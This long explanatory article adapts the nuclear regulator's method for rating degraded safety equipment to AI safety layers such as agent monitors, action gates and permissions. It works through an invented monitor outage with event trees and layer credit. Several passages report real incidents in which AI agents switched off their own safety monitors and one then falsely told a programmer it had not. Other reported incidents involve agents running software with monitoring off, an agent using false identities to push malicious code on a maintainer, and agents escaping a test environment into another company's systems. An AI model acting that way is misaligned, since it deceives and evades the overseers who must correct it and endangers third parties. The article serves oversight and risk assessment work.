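# Rating the safety significance of failed or weakened safety layers in AI systems

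## What is being rated when a safety layer fails

A safety layer is any control that can stop or limit harm from an AI system, such as a filter on what users may ask for, a gate on what a software agent may do, a monitor that reads the agent's activity, or a person who must approve risky steps. Companies that run AI systems usually stack several layers because they expect each one to miss something. Sometimes a layer turns out to have been off for a while, or to have covered less or missed more than its owners believed. Such a period is a degraded condition, and the written statement of it that someone has to rate is a finding. Rating a finding's safety significance means estimating how much the degraded condition added to the probability of serious harm. Nuclear regulators routinely make such estimates for reactor equipment. The practice is new for AI and borrows most of its methods from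 other fields.

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs code by itself, on its internal systems around the clock. A second model, the monitor, reads the record of the agent's actions and alerts the security team when something looks wrong. An engineer discovers that a configuration change turned the monitor off ten days earlier, and she turns it back on. The team searches the logs and finds no leaked data or deleted files, but it still has to rate how serious the outage was.

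The example is invented, but OpenAI disclosed similar incidents in October 2026. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that one of the company's agents was told not to send messages on the workplace chat app and took this as permission to switch off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) quotes a company statement that no external party was affected.

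Such cases are not rare. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing a report by Axios, describes tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models bypassed monitors and guardrails. Most have caused no known tangible harm, so a triage rule that ranks harmless incidents last would give most of them the lowest priority.

### Why "no harm occurred" settles little

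Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice during ordinary work, from hidden ones, which they do not. A former ExxonMobil engineer explains the difference in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A driver notices a flat tyre but may not discover that the spare is also flat until they need it at the roadside. Equipment that people need only in emergencies tends to fail in this hidden way, so it seems fine until an emergency comes.

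A dead monitor is like a flat spare tire in that the agent's daily work does not depend on it, so ten days without a known incident are little evidence of whether anyone would have caught a bad action on the eleventh. The monitor would also have reported any trouble during those ten days, so the lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems that nothing bad happened. The log search only partly makes up for the missing reports.

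A harmless outcome can also hang on a single surviving safeguard. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute gave advanced agents a cybersecurity exercise, and in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions in the real world, as Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts. Investigators found no resulting harm. But in one run an agent tried to place malicious code in an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, and what stopped it was that the maintainer refused. (The 10 in 122 is a measured figure, but from tests that allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards on purpose. It is no failure rate for ordinary products.)

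### The layers a harmful action meets

To judge how much risk an outage added, a rater needs to know which other layers were in place. The first layer is trained refusal, the model's learned disposition to decline harmful requests. Input and output filters surround the model. Anthropic describes the safety classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model as separate AI systems that block dangerous cybersecurity uses. If the model can use tools, an action gate checks a tool call before it runs. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, gives the example of a server that rejects any refund over a limit, whatever the model writes. The sandbox, a closed environment in which the agent runs, and the agent's permissions then limit what an executed action can reach.

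Monitors watch what gets through. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several stages of monitoring at OpenAI: probes look for patterns in the model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents read the whole transcript before deciding whether to call a person. Human approval requires a person to agree before a consequential step goes ahead. The last layer is incident response, in which people cut off access, undo changes and contain the damage.

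Real deployments depart from this order. Approval often comes before the gate, some monitors read the logs hours later, and a chatbot without tools needs no sandbox. Trained refusal fits the list awkwardly because Srivastava defines a deployment control as something outside the model's own judgment, which excludes it. Refusal is a layer like any other when a user asks for help with an attack. But when the agent itself starts an unauthorised action, its training has already failed to prevent it, so an assessor who counts refusal as a later layer counts it twice.

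### An event tree for the ten-day outage

The standard tool for working through such a sequence is the event tree. It starts from one event and branches into success or failure at each safety system and operator action, with a probability on every branch. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees, and of the related fault trees, to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

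The event at the root is the initiating event, which requires the safety layers to act. Suppose it is the agent starting to send confidential code to an outside address. The end state, at the far end, is the harm whose probability the rating measures, in this case the code leaving the company. For a nuclear plant, the end state is core damage, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes how nuclear analysts quantify the sequences that lead to it.

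Between the two, the assessor needs a miss rate for each layer, which is the share of harmful cases it fails to stop. Recovery is what people do after the initiating event to restore a failed layer or stop the harm in time. Exposure is how long the degraded condition lasted, or how many actions passed through it. Counting actions is often better for software, because if an agent sat idle for eight of the ten days, the monitor could have missed harmful actions only on the other two.

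All the numbers that follow are invented. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day, so the exposure over the ten days is 100,000 actions. One action in 100,000 is an attempt to send code outside, so there is one initiating event on average in that time. The action gate misses 1 attempt in 10. The permissions fail to block 1 in 10 of the attempts the gate misses. A working monitor misses 1 in 10 of the attempts that get past the permissions. After an alert, the security team intervenes too late 1 time in 10, and without an alert nobody intervenes.

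| What happens to the attempt | Monitor on | Monitor off |
|---|---|---|
| The gate stops it | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The gate misses it, the permissions stop it | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Both miss it, the monitor alerts, the team stops it | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Both miss it, the monitor alerts, the team is too late | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Both miss it and nobody receives an alert | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Code leaves the company (sum of the two rows above) | 0.0019 | 0.01 |

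The baseline risk is the risk over the same exposure when every layer works normally. Here it is 0.0019, or about 1 in 500. During the outage, the risk was 0.01, or 1 in 100. The risk increase is the difference, 0.0081, or roughly 1 in 120. Strictly, these figures are expected numbers of leaks, but at this size they are almost the same as probabilities. The multiplication is also valid only if the layers fail independently, so it is wrong whenever a single cause can defeat two of them.

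The tree shows that ten days without a leak prove little, because the company should expect that result whether the monitor is on or off. With the monitor off, 990 in 1,000 such periods would end without a leak, compared with 998 in 1,000 with it on. If the same outage had lasted a year, the chance of at least one leak would have been close to 1 in 3.

Losing the monitor also meant losing the security team's response, because the team was on duty throughout but had no alerts to act on. A test by OpenAI suggests how much time to respond a monitor can provide. In July 2026, the company's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI firm Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the record of the attack through its newer monitoring. According to Business Today, the alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI measured this itself,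 on an incident it already knew about. With monitoring off, a security team could not have used those 30 hours to respond.

Severity does not appear in the table because the tree holds the end state fixed. Many risk methods instead multiply probability by severity, which fails when severity is extreme. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)*, a comparison of AI safety cases with established safety practice, observes that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity term would appear infinite. Every finding would then get the top grade. Fixing the end state avoids this, but it means that a 1 in 120 chance of leaked code and a 1 in 120 chance of something much worse need separate ratings.

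Srivastava puts the pieces in one formula. For a configured system A, the expected loss from failures, per request or action, is

E[L | A] = P(F | A) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H, F, A]

where F is a technical failure, H is harm that results after the controls have acted, and S is the severity of that harm. A dead monitor mostly raises the middle factor. It can raise the last one as well, since a control may limit how far damage spreads, and if an agent can tell that nobody is watching, the first factor may not hold still either.

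### Powers of ten and layer credit

Few inputs to such a tree are known well enough to justify two significant figures. Assessors who have hundreds or thousands of risks to compare often round each probability to the nearest power of ten, as the engineer in MIRI's series describes: 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000. Wisakanto and colleagues also recommend bands an order of magnitude wide for AI, because historical data on severe events are scarce or missing.

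Layer credit applies this habit to safety layers. A layer that fails 1 time in 10 gets one point, and a layer that fails 1 time in 100 gets two. Credit is −log₁₀ of the failure probability, so multiplying probabilities becomes adding points. In the example, the gate and the permissions get one point each. The monitor and the security team together fail 19 times in 100, which is 0.72 points and rounds up to one. With one initiating event expected, three points give a baseline risk of 1 in 1,000, and turning the monitor off leaves two points, or a risk of 1 in 100. The exact baseline was nearly twice the rounded one, but that error is small compared with the uncertainty about how often an agent tries to leak code.

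If R is the risk with a layer gone, and m is the share of cases that normally get past that layer, then losing it increases the risk by R × (1 − m). That increase is 90% of R for a layer that misses 1 in 10 cases and 99.9% of R for one that misses 1 in 1,000. So once a layer was reasonably good, how good it was hardly affects the increase. The increase depends mainly on R, which is determined by how often trouble starts and what was left to stop it.

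### Harm, significance and blame

People who call an incident "serious" may mean that it did damage, that it could easily have done damage, or that somebody behaved badly. Safety significance concerns only the second of these.

Scales for rating damage done already exist. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which an AI classifier applies to public incident reports, has five levels from Negligible to Catastrophic in each of 13 categories of harm. Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the ten-day outage would be rated Negligible in every category. That rating is correct as a record of harm, but it doesn't help decide what to fix. A scale in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), adapted from the US military's system-safety standard, is more helpful because it ties each of its four levels to a response. Failures at the top two levels go to a human, those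 at the third are sampled periodically, and software handles or defers those at the lowest. But this scale grades the effect of an agent's failure on its current task, so it can't grade an outage during which the agent happened to do its job.

The opposite mistake is to treat a weak layer as a disaster narrowly averted. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic failure modes, argues that even a validated boundary for adequate control would identify a deficiency, not demonstrate that catastrophe follows. In the invented case, the company ran an added risk of 1 in 120, which is a real risk but not a near-catastrophe.

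Rating a failure is separate from assigning blame for it. After the October disclosures, OpenAI could not say whether its agents had been overzealous in following instructions or had a tendency to evade monitoring, but a rater can estimate how much risk the missing alerts added without settling who was at fault. The cause still matters because it affects the probabilities. An agent inclined to evade monitors will probably start more incidents and may defeat other layers too, while a mistake in copied code suggests neither. Using the rating as a reprimand also gives engineers a reason to report the next outage late.

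### Where the method stands

Probabilistic risk assessment, which includes event trees, is mature in nuclear power, aerospace and the process industries. The US nuclear regulator even converts the estimated increase in risk from a weakness into a colour grade. Scholars of AI governance often borrow from the nuclear field, though much of the borrowing concerns other matters. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) sorts 43 works that use the analogy into four problem areas: domestic safety regulation, the early history of the technology, international security, and treaties and institutions.

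Wisakanto and colleagues have gone furthest in applying the discipline itself to AI. Assessors using their framework trace causal paths from a system's capabilities to harm in society, give each path a likelihood band and a severity band, and gather the results in a report card. The framework assesses a whole system rather than one outage. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discipline does not transfer to AI. Engineers can model a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators and breakers, but a neural network cannot be divided into components like these, and it may fail in ways that nobody included in the analysis. Jackson and colleagues similarly object that the classical method assumes analysts can list the failure modes in advance.

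The objection to component analysis applies more to some parts of a safety-layer rating than to others. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that component analysis works for traditional software with well-defined modules, and many gates and permission checks are software of this kind. Monitors and filters that are themselves neural networks are harder to characterise. The initiating event is also harder to characterise, because it depends on what the agent or its users will attempt.

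Developers more often write safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. Jackson and colleagues see these as a complement to risk models, which can supply the probabilities that a safety case needs as evidence. In practice, the numbers may be missing. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers wanted to know how critical the hazard was, judged by severity, exposure and controllability. The developer had not provided this analysis, so the reviewers made their own best-effort assessment.

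There appears to be no agreed scale for rating the significance of a degraded AI safety layer. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus even on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that established risk and reliability methods have had comparatively limited application to the most advanced systems. Under Srivastava's November 2026 proposal, a safeguard earns credit only when someone has shown that it works under realistic failure, a requirement that a rating would also need. But the proposal deliberately produces no composite risk score, and Srivastava notes that nobody has validated it empirically.

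The closest thing to a scale is the Jailbreak Rating Framework from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards, and Anthropic has also published an early draft of its own framework for rating jailbreak severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's framework scores each technique from zero to three on the capability an attacker gains, the range of uses, the ease of deployment and the ease of discovery, then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. It covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. None of the four scores measures how long a layer was down or which other layers were still working, so the framework can't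 rate the ten-day outage.

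## The nuclear procedure for rating a degraded condition

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a scale to rate degraded safety equipment since 2000. When its inspectors find that a pump or valve at a power reactor could not have done its job, they use the Significance Determination Process to estimate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage. They then rate the finding Green, White, Yellow or Red, from least to most serious. The plant company handles a Green finding through its own repair programme, while a higher colour can bring extra inspections.

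The NRC's *Significance Determination of Reactor Inspection Findings for At-Power Situations* (December 2000) sets out a three-phase procedure for rating findings at running reactors. In Phase 1, an inspector screens out findings that clearly matter little. In Phase 2, the inspector makes a rough estimate. The inspector can do this on paper, using a worksheet for the plant and the document's short tables. In Phase 3, a specialist risk analyst checks that estimate and refines or replaces it. Analysts now do the harder calculations on computer models.

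### Phase 1: screening

An inspector first records the known facts: which equipment was degraded, for how long, and which safety function it served. The inspector leaves out hypothetical failures. To prove that a plant could cope, designers routinely assume that one extra component fails, but an inspector who made that assumption would be rating a condition that never existed.

When a component is only partly damaged, the inspector can start by assuming that it has failed completely. The NRC compares a valve that has a broken wire with one whose gearbox grease has hardened. The valve with the broken wire cannot open, while the other might, but the inspector can initially treat both as unable to open. The inspector needs more facts, such as how stiff the grease was, only if the result is higher than Green. A rater could likewise first assume that a weakened AI monitor caught nothing.

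The inspector then works through a list of yes-or-no questions. For equipment meant to stop an accident, many of the questions concern a train, a set of pumps, valves and breakers that can deliver a whole safety function by itself. The finding moves to Phase 2 if an entire system lost its function, or if a single train was out of action for longer than the plant's licence conditions allow. A design flaw that caused no loss of function is Green. A finding that affects two or more areas of safety, for instance by making an accident more likely and weakening the response to it, goes straight to Phase 2. Fires, floods, earthquakes and severe weather have their own questions because the Phase 2 worksheets do not cover them.

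### Phase 2: how likely the equipment was to be needed

The rough estimate starts with the initiating events in which the lost equipment would have mattered. For each one, the inspector looks up a letter in a table, based on how often the event happens and how long the equipment was degraded.

| How often the event happens | Example | Over 30 days | 3 to 30 days | Under 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
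| Once in 10 years or more often | Reactor trip (a sudden shutdown) | A | B | C |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Loss of power from the grid | B | C | D |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Rupture of a steam generator tube | C | D | E |
| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | Medium-sized break in the cooling system | D | E | F |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | Large break in the cooling system | E | F | G |
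| Less than once in 100,000 years | Rupture of the reactor vessel | F | G | H |

Each step down or to the right makes the event about ten times less likely to have happened while the equipment was degraded. The columns differ by a factor of ten because 30 days is roughly a tenth of a year and three days is roughly a hundredth. The frequencies in the upper rows can come from experience, and for the detailed phase the NRC points analysts to event rates at US plants from 1987 to 1995. The frequencies in the bottom rows have to be estimates because no one has 100,000 years of reactor observations.

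The inspector uses the best estimate of the exposure time. If nobody knows when the equipment failed, the inspector uses half the time since it was last known to work. The licence may allow a train to be out of service for a few days, but the inspector does not subtract those days, because the failure was unplanned for the whole period.

A finding can also make the initiating event more likely. For example, loose metal parts inside a steam generator could damage its tubes. The inspector may then move the event to the next more frequent row. The NRC allows the frequency to change only in steps of a factor of ten and acknowledges that the choice rests on judgement alone.

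### Phase 2: credit for what still worked

Next, the inspector asks what else could have prevented core damage. The NRC gives each remaining defence the layer credit described earlier, one point for each power of ten in its reliability.

| What remained | Assumed chance that it fails | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the failed equipment by plant staff | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| One train | 1 in 100 | 2 |
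| One system with several similar trains | 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| Two diverse trains | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |

These probabilities are generic assumptions, not measurements from the plant under inspection. A train that depends on a steam-driven pump is an exception and gets one point instead of two. An inspector can give the recovery point only if certain conditions hold, such as enough time to act.

A system with several similar trains gets three points no matter how many trains it has. Two trains that failed independently would get four points, but similar trains can fail together for a shared reason, such as the same bad part or maintenance mistake. Two trains count as diverse only if analysts do not consider them vulnerable to the same cause of failure.

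Points add up only when each defence could do the job alone. If a function needs several things to work together, it gets only the points of the weakest one. In an NRC example, an emergency cooling function needs two pump systems worth three points each and an operator action worth two, so the function gets two points. If the second pump system loses one of its two trains, it drops to two points, and the function still gets two. If it loses both trains, the function gets none, apart from any point for recovery.

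Equipment can receive points only if the company monitors it under the federal maintenance rule, because the NRC wants at least minimal assurance that credited equipment meets reliability goals set in advance.

### Phase 2: the colour

The inspector now has a letter for likelihood and a number for remaining credit, and uses them to look up a colour in the NRC's matrix, which has a row for each letter and a column for each credit from 0 to 6. The table below gives the same information in less space by listing the credits that lead to each colour.

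| Likelihood | Credit for Red | Credit for Yellow | Credit for White | Credit for Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| B | 0 to 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or 6 |
| C | 0 or 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| E | never | 0 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| F | never | never | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| G | never | never | never | 0 to 6 |
| H | never | never | never | 0 to 6 |

All 56 cells of the matrix can be reproduced by addition. The letters A to H are numbered 1 to 8, and the credit is added to that number. A total of 7 or more is Green, 6 is White, 5 is Yellow, and 4 or less is Red. This works because both numbers are counts of powers of ten.

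Suppose a pump needed after a reactor trip could not start for six weeks. Trips are frequent and the exposure was over 30 days, so the likelihood is A, which counts as 1. One other train and one system with several trains could still have cooled the reactor, which adds 2 + 3 = 5 points. The total is 6, so the finding is White.

Suppose the cause was a switch in the wrong position, and staff could have found it and started the pump in time. Recovery adds one point, the total becomes 7, and the finding is Green. If the logs showed that the switch had been wrong for only ten days, the likelihood would be B and the total would again be 7, even without credit for recovery. Whether the regulator steps in can therefore depend on one judgement about what staff could have done, or one fact about when the trouble began.

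A single failure usually matters in several accident sequences. The sequence with the highest colour sets the first estimate, but several small contributions could add up to a larger one, so the NRC also uses a counting rule. If three or more sequences fall in Green cells that touch a White cell, each totalling exactly 7, an analyst must review the finding. The same rule applies at the higher colour boundaries.

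### Phase 3: detailed analysis

A specialist analyst reviews any finding that seems to be above Green, is close to the boundary or is controversial. The analyst uses full probabilistic risk assessment techniques and can depart from the tables. The analyst may find that a loss the inspector treated as total was only partial, or that an assumption about the plant was wrong.

At this stage, more information often lowers the colour rating, because inspectors are supposed to start with pessimistic assumptions. By 2021 the NRC wanted analysts to be realistic in the final evaluation. Its *Technical Basis for Significance Determination Process* (2021) told staff not to be cautious merely because a number was uncertain, and not to offset an optimistic guess in one place with a pessimistic one elsewhere. An analyst can still set a doubtful input to its worst value to show that the input doesn't affect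 the colour.

Estimating human error was a weak point from the beginning. In 2000 the NRC acknowledged that experts disagreed about which method to use. Analysts could generally accept the method in the company's own risk model if the company had fixed any significant problems NRC staff had raised with it.

### The numbers behind the colours

The NRC's current manual chapter, *Significance Determination Process* (2026), defines each colour by the increase in core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. A second scale, for the frequency of a large early release of radioactivity, has thresholds ten times lower.

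| Colour | Significance | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Very low | 10⁻⁶ or less | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| White | Low | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁷, up to 10⁻⁶ |
| Yellow | Moderate | Above 10⁻⁵, up to 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁶, up to 10⁻⁵ |
| Red | High | Above 10⁻⁴ | Above 10⁻⁵ |

The December 2000 procedure used the same three boundaries for core damage, and its matrix is consistent with them. For example, an event with likelihood A is expected 0.1 to 1 times during a full year of exposure. With five points of credit, it leads to core damage once in 100,000 occurrences. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, which is the White band.

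A red rating begins at an increase of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the NRC notes that even at that level enough safety margin may remain to protect the public.

The boundaries come from regulatory policy. The NRC already had guidelines for permanent changes to a plant, which required any increase in risk to be small. In 2000 it reasoned that a company leaving a weakness uncorrected would in effect be accepting a permanent increase of the same kind, so it measured findings on the same scale. An AI developer could copy the arithmetic but not the boundaries, because these depend on how much core damage risk a nuclear regulator will tolerate.

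### Averaging over a year

A degraded condition may last only weeks, while core damage frequency is an annual figure. Analysts therefore average the two levels of risk over the year. If f is the fraction of the year for which the equipment was degraded, then

CDF(new) = f × CDF(degraded) + (1 − f) × CDF(baseline)

Subtracting the baseline gives the increase that determines the colour:

ΔCDF = f × (CDF(degraded) − CDF(baseline))

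An invented plant has a baseline of 1 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which rises to 6 × 10⁻⁵ while a pump is broken, as it is for a tenth of the year. The new annual figure is 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The increase is 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the finding is White.

The 2021 basis document misprints this formula. It multiplies both terms by the fraction of the year during which the equipment was degraded, but the baseline term needs the remaining fraction. With the misprint, the invented plant's new annual figure would be 0.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is below its baseline and would imply that breaking the pump made the reactor safer. The December 2000 procedure has the correct version, with the time the equipment was available in one term and the time it was unavailable in the other.

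Analysts can also calculate the risk increase over the exposure period, as in the example of the ten-day monitor outage, and get the same number. With either method, a severe weakness that lasts two days can get the same colour as a mild one that lasts two months.

The NRC prefers the annual figure partly because it also tracks plants through performance indicators, such as how often safety systems are unavailable, whose thresholds it set in annual terms. It also treats a finding as a symptom of an underlying problem, and expects similar failures to recur at the same rate unless the company fixes that problem. Under that assumption, an annual figure makes sense even for a failure that happened once.

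### Why only deficient performance counts

Some equipment at a large plant will fail even when everyone does their job. Staff also take equipment out of service for testing and maintenance. The baseline risk already includes both, so the process rates a degraded condition only when deficient performance by the company caused it. If a pump fails because the company never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure, the failed pump is the degraded condition and the lack of an adequate procedure is the finding.

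Suppose a pump fails because of a bad procedure while a second pump is out for scheduled service. The reactor is then much more exposed than with only one pump missing, but the analyst still enters the second pump at its average availability over time rather than as out of service. According to the NRC, earlier enforcement had apparently tended to escalate penalties for such coincidences, which punished companies for bad luck or useful maintenance.

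The rule suits a regulator that wants to judge how well a company runs its plant, but it leaves some risks without a colour rating. If a component fails and nobody performed badly, the NRC treats the failure as part of the baseline and uses other procedures to consider whether its own requirements are adequate. A rule like this would exclude many AI findings. For example, a monitor may miss a kind of attack that nobody knew how to detect, and its owner would still want to know how much risk that added.

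Blame matters only in determining whether a finding enters the process. The finding's colour depends on which equipment was affected and how long it was affected, so a careless mistake and an understandable one get the same colour if they disable the same pump for the same length of time.

### Findings that overlap in time

When two independent mistakes disable two pieces of equipment in the same week, analysts rate each finding as though the other mistake had not happened. As with maintenance, the reasoning is that neither mistake caused the other, so the overlap was chance.

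Rating errors separately can understate their combined risk. For example, suppose a plant has two diverse trains to deal with a medium-sized break in the cooling system, and unrelated errors disable both for the same two weeks. The likelihood is E, or 5. When the inspector rates the first error, the other train counts as healthy and adds two points, so the total is 7 and the finding is Green. The second error is Green for the same reason. But with both trains disabled, the plant gets no credit, so the total is 5, which is Yellow. The combined condition is about a hundred times riskier than either separate rating indicates.

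If one bad procedure had disabled both trains, the NRC would have treated the failures as a single finding and rated their combined effect Yellow. The colour therefore depends on how inspectors trace the causes, even though the reactor would have been equally exposed either way.

The NRC deals with accumulation later, through its Action Matrix, which uses a plant's findings and performance indicators to set the level of oversight. The matrix allows the NRC to respond to several White findings together. But the NRC treats a Green finding as needing no further engagement once the company is dealing with it, so two Green findings may have little effect on the level of oversight. Managers can depart from the matrix if they think it has produced the wrong response. When the NRC decides how to respond to an actual event, it counts everything that was out of service, whatever the reason.

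The December 2000 procedure instead had inspectors assess concurrent deficiencies together, where applicable, to find their total effect on core damage frequency, and then give each one its own colour. This approach fits AI systems better. If a company's monitor and action gate were both off on the same days, separate ratings would help the company fix each cause, but only the combined figure would show how much risk it had run.

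### From notebooks to computer models

In 2000, the plant worksheets came in printed notebooks. The NRC planned to complete about 20 a month until March 2001 and to put them on its website. By 2021, inspectors and analysts were using computer models of individual plants, run in a program called SAPHIRE. Inspectors can explore a finding in a simplified module, but detailed evaluations require a qualified analyst.

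The models can represent far more sequences than a worksheet, but fewer people understand them. The NRC estimates that an experienced inspector needs 18 to 24 months of training to begin independent risk analysis, and that most analysts need several years to grasp the subtler assumptions. It warns that people without this training tend to use the models as a "black box" and rely on results they cannot explain.

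The NRC reissued the manual chapter on 30 April 2026, along with about two dozen related documents listed in its *Inspection Manual Change Notice ADVANCE SDP* (2026). The revision followed a review required by the ADVANCE Act, a US law on nuclear energy. It mainly changed how inspectors separate minor problems, which get no colour, from Green findings. The NRC states that the revision did not change how staff evaluate findings that may be above Green.

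### When the numbers are missing

The significance of some findings can't be calculated because no suitable tool exists or the inputs are unavailable. The NRC first issued Appendix M, a qualitative procedure for these findings, on 22 December 2006, according to a draft of its *Technical Basis for Non-Quantitative Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making* (2016). An older edition of *Appendix M* explains that assessments of such findings had depended on engineering judgement and regulatory experience. The appendix was meant to make that judgement more consistent.

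Managers could easily use a qualitative method to get around unwelcome numbers. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* (Appendix M) therefore forbids them from using it on the grounds that another method's colour seems too high or too low. They must keep that colour and, if they think it leads to the wrong response, ask to depart from the Action Matrix. In most cases, a panel of managers must also approve the use of Appendix M before the evaluation begins.

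An AI developer will probably need such a route more often than a nuclear regulator, because it has much less data about failure rates. The ban on switching methods after seeing the result would be just as useful in AI development.

### Who decides, and how quickly

Inspectors can close a Green finding themselves, but anything higher goes to the Significance and Enforcement Review Panel. The NRC's *Significance and Enforcement Review Panel (SERP) Process* (2026) sets out the panel's four voting members: a manager from the office responsible for the finding, one from the reactor oversight division, one from the relevant technical division and one from the enforcement office. Before the panel meets, a second qualified analyst has at least five working days to review the risk calculation, including its main assumptions, treatment of uncertainty and consistency with similar past cases.

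The panel decides by consensus, meaning that every member can at least generally accept the outcome. The director of the reactor oversight division, or a designee, judges whether the panel has reached consensus. If it has not, each member writes a one-page statement of their position and the panel meets again, typically within two weeks. If the members still disagree, the matter goes to more senior managers.

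The first decision is preliminary. If missing information could move the finding across several colours, the panel can label it "greater than Green" and ask the company for that information. The company can respond in writing or at a public conference, and can sometimes appeal against the final decision. The NRC insists that this is not a negotiation and that its staff alone are responsible for the result. Staff need a reasonable basis for their assumptions but do not have to prove them.

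The NRC aims to issue a final decision within 255 days of identifying the problem. That pace is tolerable partly because companies usually repair the equipment at once, so the condition is over by the time it is rated. An AI company that took 255 days might be rating a safety layer for a model it had since replaced.

### Criticism of the process

The manual's revision history records much of the criticism, most of it from inside the agency, and delay comes up repeatedly. The NRC's *Change Notice 03-010* (2003) introduced a 90-day goal for reaching a decision. By 2005, the NRC was attributing delays to complex issues, missing tools and a lack of expertise, and it added early planning meetings for difficult findings. In 2018, after reviewing how it resolved findings, it introduced a board of managers to plan the work on any finding that might be rated above Green. It moved to the 255-day target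 in 2020.

In 2021 the NRC also wrote that the resources spent on additional reviews were often out of proportion to the final significance of the condition and to the action that followed. It let staff stop the analysis, acknowledge the uncertainty and decide on the best available information. This is sensible when more work would not change the response, but less so when a finding is near the boundary between two colours, where one disputed assumption can decide the rating.

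A more basic objection is that most of the inputs are uncertain by a factor of several or more. The NRC replies that the bands are wide enough to absorb ordinary variation and that an open discussion of the assumptions will expose the rest. The bands are wide enough when an estimate falls in the middle of one, but not in the six-week pump failure above, where one point for recovery separated White from Green. In that case, the result depends on whether people who know the plant can examine and challenge that point.

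The NRC designed the process to be open to technically knowledgeable people, including those outside the agency, but it has restricted public access to the plant models since the attacks of September 2001. It acknowledges that this has made it harder for the public to discuss the risk at a particular plant. To partly compensate, it requires staff to document the assumptions that most influenced a decision and to publish the reasons as far as security allows.

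Other objections concern consistency and definitions. A formal dissent by NRC staff (2014-02) is among the background documents for a 2016 revision that clarified how a finding relates to the degraded condition it causes. In 2024 the NRC added a guide to deciding what counts as the best available information (*Change Notice 24-044*). The 2026 reissue was partly a response to inspectors' inconsistent judgements about whether problems at the bottom of the scale were minor or Green. The NRC moved that decision into the more structured significance procedure. Inspectors who want to depart from the screening result now need agreement from a review board and approval from a division director.

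## Describing the degraded layer and the harm it guards against

An NRC inspector writes about a particular valve with a known function. The scope and function of an AI safety layer are less clear. One monitor may cover one product fully and another hardly at all, and may serve several purposes, and its owner may adjust it every week. There appears to be no standard form for an AI finding, but much of the NRC's form also applies to AI.

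### What a finding should contain

Suppose the company with the ten-day monitor outage writes this in its incident log: "Agent monitoring was temporarily unavailable because of a configuration issue. No impact." A rater could do nothing with that. This version is usable:

> From 3 to 13 March, a configuration change disabled the monitor that reads the coding agent's actions. The monitor is meant to alert the security team in time to stop confidential code from leaving the company. The outage covered every session of the agent on internal systems, about 100,000 actions by the server's count, and no other model or product. The action gate and the permissions worked throughout, according to their logs. An engineer found the fault by chance while moving files. The start date comes from the configuration history. The team assumes, but has not tested, that the monitor worked properly before the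 change.

From this, a rater can work out the exposure and see which layers remained. The team has also separated what it knows from what it assumes, and has removed the phrase "no impact" because a lack of impact can be due to luck as much as safety. The NRC wants enough detail for a knowledgeable reader to reconstruct the rating.

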